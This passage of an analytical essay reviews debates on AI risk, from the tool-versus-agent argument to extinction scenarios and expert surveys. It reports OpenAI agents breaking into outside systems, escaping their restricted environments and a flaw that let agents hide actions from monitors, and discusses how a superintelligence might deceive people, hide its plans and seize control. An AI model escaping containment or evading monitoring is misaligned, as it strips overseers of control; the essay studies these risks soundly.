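They also disagreed about how well people understood existing software. Karnofsky said that he could make no sense of Google Maps' raw calculations, but that its map made the result clear. Yudkowsky's example was the program that had won a million-dollar contest to predict which films Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be very hard to work out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good ways of finding out, but he had not checked. Yudkowsky added that it was just as hard to learn why a trained neural network classified something the way it did. This argument became much stronger after the ImageNet contest a few months later.

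Language models have since supplied rough versions of all four parts. They understand ordinary requests well, which supports Karnofsky's optimism. Their explanations are also fluent, but a convincing explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Developers have trained them partly on people's ratings, so a pleasing answer can score higher than an accurate one. Yudkowsky warned about this kind of scoring, which affects a system that only gives advice as much as one that acts.

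### Does software usually ask first?

Karnofsky told Tallinn that practically all software worked with people by offering predictions and suggestions. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had noticed only the programs that deal with people directly. Computers rearrange their memory and cars change their fuel mix without human approval. High-speed trading programs place orders within microseconds. Factory robots move by themselves rather than using flashing bracelets to show workers how to move.

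Yudkowsky was right about how most software works, but his examples weaken Karnofsky's argument less than they seem to. Engineers let an engine controller act alone because it has a narrow job and they have tested it thoroughly. Karnofsky expected people to give an AGI more freedom in the same way, dropping human checks one at a time as experience showed they were unnecessary. The trading programs are a better counterexample, since the flash crash of 2010 had shown that their owners' confidence could be misplaced.

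Yudkowsky also denied that the Institute had been negligent in not discussing tool AI. He listed respected researchers and writers, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, who had not seen it as the obvious solution. One reader countered that the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng thought it the most likely approach. These opinions are weak evidence about whether tool AI would work. Karnofsky was right in his narrower complaint that the Institute had published no clear answer, and Muehlhauser conceded this.

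### The pressure to build agents

Several of Karnofsky's critics accepted that a tool might be safer but thought people would build agents anyway. Tallinn said that groups with rival tools would be under enormous pressure to cut the time each machine spent waiting for a person. If a job took 200 steps and the machine needed two seconds for each, it would finish alone in under seven minutes. Having a person spend 30 seconds approving each step would add an hour and 40 minutes.

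Karnofsky replied that this argument, even if correct, did not support the Institute's work on *Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are designed to make its actions good for humanity. In his view, a programmer short-sighted and greedy enough to ignore conventional wisdom and release an untested AGI to gain power would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendly AI, even if the Institute had finished one. Karnofsky concluded that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

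Karnofsky's answer is a good one for reckless programmers, but he overlooked careful ones who believe they will go out of business if they sell only advice. They would have good reason to use a theory that made agents safer, as long as it did not slow them down too much. Karnofsky also did not explain who would enforce the security measures against a company or government determined to build an agent.

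One reader compared his proposal to asking the scientists of the 1930s and 1940s to agree not to build an atomic bomb. Another pointed out that nobody seemed to have built the most extreme nuclear weapons, such as cobalt bombs, so people do sometimes choose not to build a weapon. But an AI agent can earn money every day until something goes wrong, while nobody profits from setting off a bomb that would ruin the world.

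### From chatbots to agents

At first, Karnofsky seemed right that AI would by default be built as a tool. Language models reached the public as programs that answered questions, and people decided what to do with the answers. In April 2023, contributors to a forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, disagreed about who had been right. One thought both sides "fairly wrong", because the systems were more general than supporters of tool AI had expected but showed very little ability to act as agents. Another thought development was already heading towards agents and said it would be very surprising if, five years later, the best systems still could not carry out long series of actions on their own.

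It took less than five years. *OpenAI for Developers in 2025* describes how reasoning, conversation and tool use had come together in OpenAI's flagship models by the second half of that year. *Tool use* means that the model itself operates tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, which lets it act. The term is confusing because this is nearly the opposite of what Karnofsky meant by *tool AI*.

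The same language model can serve as an adviser or as part of an agent, depending on the software around it. If the software shows the model's text to a person, the model is an adviser. If the software runs the text as a command and sends back the result so that the model can choose its next command, the system is an agent. This loop is essentially Tallinn's master program. Karnofsky was therefore right that programmers can separate calculation from action, but they can also easily rejoin the two, as Tallinn argued. To build agents, developers added this loop and also trained models to carry out long tasks.

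The essayist Gwern had given an economic reason to expect this. The 2023 discussion quotes his claim that tools would be less intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than agents. For example, a firm that wants its software repaired will usually pay more for the repair than for instructions. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reported that the company's enterprise business was overtaking its consumer business, which made such firms more important customers.

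OpenAI also found that the qualities that make agents useful can make them harder to control. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that models built for long tasks can solve difficult, open-ended problems, but that their persistence gives them more chances to do something unwanted. During limited internal use, one such model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access to it and used the failures to design new tests.

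### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the company's first pause in AI development over safety concerns. Another pause came within weeks, after a model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet.

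OpenAI then said it would pause other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month. Inference means running a trained model. Read literally, the statement still allowed staff to question a model that could only answer, so OpenAI briefly turned its most advanced agents back into something like Karnofsky's tools. This supports his claim that developers can withhold the power to act, though OpenAI did so only after an agent had got past its controls.

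The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after having teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

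Outside reviewers were less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

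OpenAI's new rules restrict agents most tightly during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a policy statement of 18 November, says that the company now trains its leading models without access to the live internet. A central control can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. But once OpenAI deploys a model internally, staff can give it access to the wider internet, workplace messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on real-time monitoring, other system safeguards and the model's alignment, its tendency to behave as its makers intend.

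Karnofsky asked for most of these security measures in 2012, although OpenAI uses them to run agents more safely rather than to stop people from launching agents. The reliance on alignment is closer to Yudkowsky's position, since an agent with broad access that takes several actions a second can do harm in thirty-five seconds, before anyone stops it.

OpenAI continued to pursue agents despite the pause. In late October, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that the company was promoting a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, for its visual reasoning and computer use. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed on 2 December to make its Astra models available in Grok Build, a programming tool owned by SpaceX.

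### Karnofsky changes his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was advocating work on the risks he had once doubted. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled first assuming that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. As he got to know researchers, he concluded that no academic field specialised in these risks and that the problem had received very little attention. He no longer took the experts' lack of concern as a sign that they had a good answer, though he did not say that a tool AI was impossible.

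He later joined Anthropic, one of the companies that make agents, to work on its policy for managing the dangers of more advanced AI. In an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that some AI developers do not believe in the risks and others may be willing to accept them, so he rejected the idea that they all want to slow down but feel forced to race. He thought that if everyone worried about AI left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining developers would eagerly take their place. In 2012 he had expected conventional wisdom to restrain everyone except the short-sighted and greedy.

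## Could a hostile or indifferent AI actually kill everyone?

An AI agent that escaped its owners could do great damage, but most of the damage people can picture falls far short of human extinction. Of the roughly 7 billion people alive in 2012, an event that killed 99.9% would have left 7 million, about the population of Hong Kong. One that killed 99.9999% would have left 7,000. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer (2025) thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so even the second event might not have caused extinction.

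The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill. A disaster that spreads through cities and air travel reaches the people near them first, so the longer it goes on, the more of the survivors are islanders, submarine crews and others out of its way. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) says that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

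Several disasters together could kill everyone. For example, a civilisation recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid. But ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks total extinction would be very hard to cause, even with a combination of threats. Unlike an asteroid, a hostile AI could look for survivors and strike again.

Humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk of extinction from natural dangers is low, below 1 in 870,000 a year by one estimate in the review. Bostrom (2009) also thought these old dangers unlikely to exterminate people soon, and expected the most severe risks to come from new technology. Past survival is not evidence about the risk from a superintelligence, because nobody has ever lived alongside one.

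### Munroe's robot apocalypse

In *Robot Apocalypse* (August 2012), Randall Munroe answered a reader who asked how long humanity would last if the robots rose up. His experience with robots, including a job working on them at NASA, had given him a low opinion of them. He supposed that every existing machine suddenly attacked people, and considered the machines one kind at a time.

Laboratory robots would fall over trying to reach the door. Parked cars might start, but most had no way of finding people to hit. Moving cars were more dangerous, at least to the people inside. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year at an average of about 30 miles an hour, which puts about 11 million cars on the road at any moment. Munroe rounded this to ten million. Their drivers would still have the steering wheel and the parking brake. Factory robots were bolted to the floor. Armed drones came closest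 to the machines in films, but they would soon run out of fuel and missiles, and many would be stuck in their hangars.

Munroe took nuclear weapons more seriously. People turn the keys, but computers pass on the orders and display the warnings, and he pointed out that they could convey false ones. Some people, though not all, would ignore a false order. By his account, then, the most dangerous machines would be those that deceived people, which they could do without moving. His remaining hope was that nuclear explosions also produce electromagnetic pulses, which destroy electronic circuits. Since computers are mostly in the same places as people, machines trying to take over could not bomb people without bombing themselves. He conceded that civilisation might still be doomed.

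Munroe's column is a comic answer to a question about robots, and it openly assumes that technology stands still and that the machines attack blindly with whatever bodies they have. A machine that could plan would not attack by sending a laboratory robot through a door. His point about electromagnetic pulses is stronger because it also applies to clever machines. Any AI that still depends on power stations and chip factories has a reason not to destroy them.

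### Working through people

People who took the danger seriously expected a superintelligence to act through people and computers rather than fight directly, much as a general relies on soldiers. It might earn or steal money, pay people who did not know who employed them, and break into computers as Stuxnet had done. It would need a network connection and a way to make payments.

This makes the lack of a body much less of an obstacle, but it gives the machine the problems of any large conspiracy. Helpers ask questions, make mistakes and go to the police. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had several thousand members and wanted to wipe out everyone else. It tried and failed to make a biological weapon, and its attacks with nerve agents, though deadly, were local. A superintelligence would plan better than the cult, but it would have to hide a far larger project, and as long as it relied on human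 helpers, they could make mistakes or expose the plan.

### Nanotechnology in a week

Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 chapter that a superintelligence would not bother with robot armies, blackmail or subtle economic pressure, because it would look for a way to change the physical world as fast as it could think. His candidate was *molecular nanotechnology*, molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves.

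He imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, which would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds and about 19,500 years of thinking in a week. He thought it might need roughly a week to get its first tools of this kind, once it could work out how proteins fold. After that, events would move at the machine's speed. It would not have to hate anyone, he wrote, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

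Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had made this scenario up, and it was very speculative. Ten years later, Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that atomically precise manufacturing did not exist and might not be feasible. But Yudkowsky was not alone in his concern. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, another chapter in the same 2008 book, said that most nanotechnology posed no great global danger but that molecular manufacturing might pose several.

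*For FAI* was an online discussion of whether nanotechnology was a good example for people worried about AI to use. One commenter, who designed arrangements of atoms for a living, accepted that molecular machines were possible but found it hard to believe that only a lack of intelligence prevented them. The commenter thought building one was roughly like making any Lego model you wanted by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded.

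The one-week timeline therefore depends on the machine's designs working almost the first time. If each round of making, testing and correcting a design took a week, a hundred rounds would take nearly two years, however fast the machine thought. Yudkowsky could answer that 19,500 years of thought would replace most of the experiments. That might be true if the machine could predict the behavior of atoms accurately enough, but the calculations become much harder with every particle added.

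AI systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold have since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins, which was one part of the scenario, but nanotechnology did not follow within a week, or within several years. This suggests that protein folding was not the main obstacle to nanotechnology. It is only a partial test, because AlphaFold is a specialised program that does not make plans, and predicting the shape of a natural protein is easier than designing a new machine.

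Physics would also limit what such machines could do. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas considered self-copying machines that consume the living world and give off heat as they work. Machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he put near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would run hotter, so people could find them sooner. This limit is reassuring only if people have a defence ready, and it applies to machines that consume all living things, which might not be necessary to kill everyone.

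### The abler opponent

A more general argument does not depend on any particular weapon. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict the moves. Similarly, people could expect to lose to a much more capable machine without knowing how it would win. Yudkowsky compared people to wolves, which cannot understand how a gun works or is made. A wolf might correctly judge that no human can outrun it or bite harder, but a human could still shoot it. On this view, proving that nanotechnology is impossible would be little comfort.

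Nobody can test the argument. If a sceptic shows that one route would fail, a supporter can reply that the machine would find another. No experiment on existing systems can settle what a far more intelligent one could do, and if such a machine did kill everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. The same argument would work just as well for hostile aliens. It could still be true, but people have no way of finding out how much to believe it.

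The comparison with chess also favours the worried side, because the players start with equal pieces and skill decides nearly everything. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a careful child can always get a draw, however intelligent the opponent. Munroe ended his column by asking whether the robots had ever played it, a reference to the film *WarGames*, in which a computer learns from the game that nobody can win a nuclear war. An AI that set out to kill everyone would start without a body, on computers that people own. But it would have far more options than a player in any board game, and people might give it the means to act by connecting it to factories, banks and laboratories.

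Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, argued in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) that every AI extinction scenario is a long chain of ifs, and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. He was right about any single plan. If a plan has five steps and each has a 50% chance of succeeding, it works about 3% of the time. But Yudkowsky expected a machine that found one path blocked to choose another. If it had 20 independent plans of this kind, there is about a 47% chance that at least one would work.

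Real plans would not be independent, because nearly all of them require the machine to stay hidden and switched on, and one failed attempt could alert everyone. Shermer quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. In this example, whether the danger is closer to 3% or 47% depends largely on whether the machine gets a second try.

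Yudkowsky also used the argument in a way that does not require it to be true. He called absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption", meaning that designers should reject any design for an AI that would hurt people if it could do anything at all. This is a sensible precaution, like building a bridge to carry twice the expected traffic, but it is not evidence that an AI would have such power.

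### The RAND study

In 2025, Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tested it by looking for one. They did not consider whether an AI would try to kill everyone, and they did not count disasters that left survivors.

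They concluded that nuclear weapons probably could not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out to target directly. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though he cites one team's estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Another team expects much less soot and a less severe outcome.

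RAND's team considered disease a plausible extinction threat. No natural disease is likely to kill everyone. Even the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas left an estimated 10% of the indigenous population alive, and a disease that killed 99.99% of today's population would leave more than 800,000 people. The team thought that engineered diseases could probably come close to killing everyone they reached, and that an AI could help them spread. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find a way to reach them too. Specialists disagree about the chance of extinction from an engineered disease. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called it "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord put it at 1 in 30 over the coming century.

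According to Vermeer, ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move to places that remained habitable, even the poles. Industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. But an AI would have to organise their production on an enormous scale, hide it from international monitors, and continue as the effects became obvious to everyone.

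The team concluded that the AI would need four things, whichever route it took. It would need the aim of causing extinction and control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or factories. It would have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough. Finally, it would have to keep operating after society collapsed, with survivors still to kill and nobody to run the power stations. Vermeer thought extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but he could not rule it out. He also thought it plausible that someone would build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without intending to.

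The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three routes chosen by people. Its more interesting objection was that the machine would not have to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

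This does make the first stage easier. But the Dutch example also shows that control is different from extinction, since most of the population survived the occupation. Armies from outside freed the Dutch, and there would be no outside armies if an AI controlled the whole world. The Observatory admitted that its scenario was speculative. Some readers were unconvinced. One asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed, and another thought the reply had unfairly changed the question from whether an AI could kill everyone to whether it could take control.

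RAND's first requirement also does not fit an indifferent machine very well. In Price's comparison with gorillas, people endanger another species without aiming to. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly describes an AI that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes and does not care whether people survive. Such an AI would not need malice, but it would still face most of the practical obstacles, since it would need enormous control over the physical world and the ability to manage without people.

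### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can test a small part of this question by measuring how much AI helps people do difficult physical work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, though participants did them separately and used a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

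Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. Those with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and got further through most of the procedures. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

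Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected AI to matter more, predicting that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the others. The result fits Munroe's broader point that the physical world is harder than it looks on a screen. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

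Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of those with access never showed it a picture of their work, and newer models have appeared since. However, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder. The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but it is very weak evidence about a superintelligence, which could hire people who already had the skills.

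### The developers' thresholds

AI companies also assess their own models against danger thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework covers cybersecurity, among other fields, and its highest level is Critical. Hacking skill is most relevant to RAND's requirement that an AI gain control of physical systems. It would do much less to help the AI survive after the people who maintained its power supply were dead.

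Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, and its policy has distinguished between helping people with basic technical training and helping groups that already have money and expertise. Hong and colleagues studied beginners, so their biology trial is evidence only about the first kind of help. An AI that planned to work through people would have strong reason to choose experts. But companies set these thresholds with catastrophes rather than extinction in mind, so a model could cross one and still be far from able to kill everyone.

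## How likely did experts think it was, and how soon?

Anyone around 2012 who wanted a figure for the danger from AI had to ask people for their opinions, because nobody can count human extinctions the way Hong and colleagues counted the beginners who finished a laboratory task. The figure depended heavily on who was asked.

### The AAAI panel

The best-known group of AI researchers to discuss the question was mostly unworried. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Horvitz's co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. They talked by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the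 risks of altering genes.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. It also favoured more research on verifying how complex programs behave. Some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study its likelihood.

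"Unlikely" could mean 5% or one in a million, and the co-chairs reported no vote or percentages. They gave few reasons, the clearest being a comparison with 1975. Biologists then had to respond urgently to new ways of modifying genes, whereas AI had advanced steadily, at a pace its researchers called somewhat disappointing. That was a good reason to expect no disaster within a few years, but a weaker reason to expect none in the long term, which was the panel's subject.

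The members knew the limits of 2009's AI programs better than almost anyone. But they had made their careers in AI and had little reason to welcome publicity that made their work sound like a threat to humanity. Selman also noted in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that five years after the panel a good fraction of AI researchers no longer shared the members' calm, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

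### The Oxford conferences

People who attended conferences on catastrophe or machine intelligence gave more alarming answers. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports what participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008 guessed were the chances of various disasters before 2100. The median guess was 5% for human extinction by superintelligent AI and 19% for human extinction from any cause.

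The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a billion people was also 5%. For nuclear war, the estimates were 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. Participants apparently thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone else too, whereas a nuclear war would leave survivors.

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", and did not report how many people had answered. They left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero. If five people answer 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the median is 5%, but two more answers of zero would lower it to 3%. The choice of audience probably mattered more, because people who don't take human extinction seriously are unlikely to attend a four-day conference about it. The same participants gave nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of killing everyone,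 the same as their figure for AI.

In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom ran another survey at a smaller Oxford conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports 35 responses, from about 41% of those present. It defined human-level machine intelligence as able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity or social skills. The median participant gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150, assuming no global catastrophe stopped progress. Two participants thought it would never happen.

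When asked about the consequences, many participants each put a lot of weight on both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes, and less on anything in between. So the group had not split into optimists and pessimists.

The form also included a question that would be settled within weeks, whether IBM's Watson would win at *Jeopardy!* The median participant gave it a 64.5% chance, and it won. One correct forecast is very little evidence of anyone's judgement, but the other forecasts could not be checked yet. Sandberg and Bostrom described their respondents as an "already self-selected group", and some had come with others who probably shared their views.

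### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups between late 2012 and mid-2013, so their results show how the choice of respondents affects the answers. They asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", an easier standard than the one in the 2011 survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the results.

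| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
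| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The groups' estimates of when such a machine would arrive differed by only about ten years, but the AGI researchers thought a catastrophe three times as likely as the most cited authors did. The AGI researchers also gave 72 of the 170 responses, so they strongly influenced the overall average. If each group had counted equally, the average chance of catastrophe would have been 14% instead of 18%.

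People in both conference groups had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised, so they knew who was asking. Most of the Greek researchers and the highly cited authors probably did not, and far fewer of them replied. The 29 highly cited authors who replied gave catastrophe an average chance of 8%. The views of the other 71 are unknown. The average for all 100 would be about 2% if those 71 all put the chance at zero, and between 16% and 17% if they all put it at 20%.

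The catastrophe figures are hard to compare with the 5% from 2008. They have no deadline, are conditional on the machine existing, and cover existential catastrophes, which can leave people alive. They are also means, which a few very high estimates can raise a lot. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the mean is nearly 10%, but the median is 1%.

Different audiences could give very different dates. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen. This question set a higher standard, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

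### Kruel's interviews

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg told Alexander Kruel in an interview that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of its arrival at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He still ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered disease a close second. TIME later reported that he talked to job applicants at DeepMind about the risks of AGI.

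William Uther, another of Kruel's interviewees, expected problems that were "less 'Terminator' and more 'Sorcerer's apprentice'". In the story, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. Uther's concern is very close to Omohundro's worry about machines that pursue a harmless goal too far, and one reader complained that Uther seemed to think the Singularity Institute had missed the point. Uther and Legg may have disagreed more about how much damage AI would do before somebody stopped it than about how it would go wrong.

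John Laird and Kristinn Thórisson were more reassuring. *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from the Icelandic research institute IIIM, credits their interview with helping to dispel concerns about AI. Pat Hayes and two other researchers gave probabilities so low that one Less Wrong reader found them hard to believe.

Readers then disagreed about how to interpret the experts' low estimates of the risk. One thought they were great news. Another replied that, for anyone with separate reasons to worry, they were bad news, because complacent researchers would take fewer precautions. A third objected that predictions of doom and predictions of safety can't both be reasons to worry more. That is correct as a rule of probability, so a reader has to decide beforehand whether experts' lack of concern is mainly evidence that they know the risk is low or mainly a sign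 that they will be careless.

Kruel emailed academics he considered noted experts and told them the interview was for Less Wrong. Those who were too busy or thought the subject ridiculous could ignore the email, so the published answers cannot show what AI researchers in general believed.

His wording also makes the answers easy to misquote. According to Gyrodiot, the last version asked how likely extinction was *if* somebody created a self-modifying AI without proof that it was safe. Someone who answered 20%, but saw only a 10% chance of such an AI being created within the century, would put the actual risk at 2%.

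### How good were the dates?

Dyer's "next couple hundred years" sounds much later than 2040 or 2050, though the dates are compatible if he meant an outer limit. A quarter of the answers in the 2011 survey put the date for a 90% chance at 2250 or later.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions, going back to the 1950s, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction, whenever it was made. One explanation is that this is close enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will prove the forecaster wrong during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for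 it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala had good reason to expect poor forecasts, because experts predict best when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day and can adjust, but someone who predicts AGI for 2040 may never find out. People are also better at predicting how long steady work will take than when somebody will have a new idea. Experts disagreed on whether AGI needed new ideas, and those who extrapolated from the growth of computing power often did not address the question.

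An error produced the paper's most quoted finding, that experts' predicted dates looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, such as by intuition or from a model, but they took it to show who was an expert. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber were among those counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

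Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 47% among futurists. Among everyone else the figure was 13%, and half of that group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. AGI researchers may have known something that others did not, but people who think AGI is near are also more likely to choose it as a career. These data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The correction does not affect the argument about feedback, which did not depend on the spreadsheet.

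Legg made one of the few forecasts that could later be checked. In December 2011 he predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. After eight years, a reader judged that separate systems had learned each ability, but that nobody seemed to have combined them. Another reader later pointed to Gato, a DeepMind system from 2022, as a late confirmation. Being about three years out is impressive for a forecast of that kind, but it doesn't show whether his range of 5% to 50% for extinction was sensible.

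### Multiplying the steps

Karnofsky often objected that the extinction scenario depends on too many uncertain steps. His summary of the Institute's case has six points. If a scenario needs six things to be true and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all six is about 26%. If each has a 50% chance, it is less than 2%. A scenario can therefore be improbable even when every step sounds plausible, and people who hear it as a story tend not to multiply the probabilities.

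The arithmetic is right, but each percentage must be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Steps that share a cause are much more likely to happen together. For example, if there is a 50% chance that intelligence is so powerful that each of the six steps has a 95% chance, and a 50% chance that it is so limited that each has only a 5% chance, then each step on its own has a 50% chance. But the chance of all six is about 37%, because in the first case all six usually happen.

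There may also be several ways to reach the same end. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, later suggested a calculation that allows for this:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

Here A is the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives, B and C are the chances that it then becomes dangerous in two different ways, such as by developing harmful goals of its own, and D is the chance that existing defences protect people. With 80% for A, 30% each for B and C, and 50% for D, the risk is about 20%. Without C it would be 12%. The bracket treats B and C as independent, so it overstates how much C adds to the risk if the same precaution would prevent both.

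People worried about AI can also reverse Karnofsky's method. To survive, people might need to discover how to make AI safe, persuade every developer to use the discovery, keep criminals from removing it, and so on. If six such requirements each had an 80% chance of being met, humanity would have only a 26% chance of surviving. The result depends on whether the list describes disaster or survival, and on how finely it is divided. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned in 2008 of a related bias, that people tend to assign a danger a higher total probability when they consider its parts separately. Karnofsky's objection is stronger against one detailed story, such as nanotechnology in a week, than against the general claim that people might lose control of something more capable than themselves.

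### A tiny chance of an enormous loss

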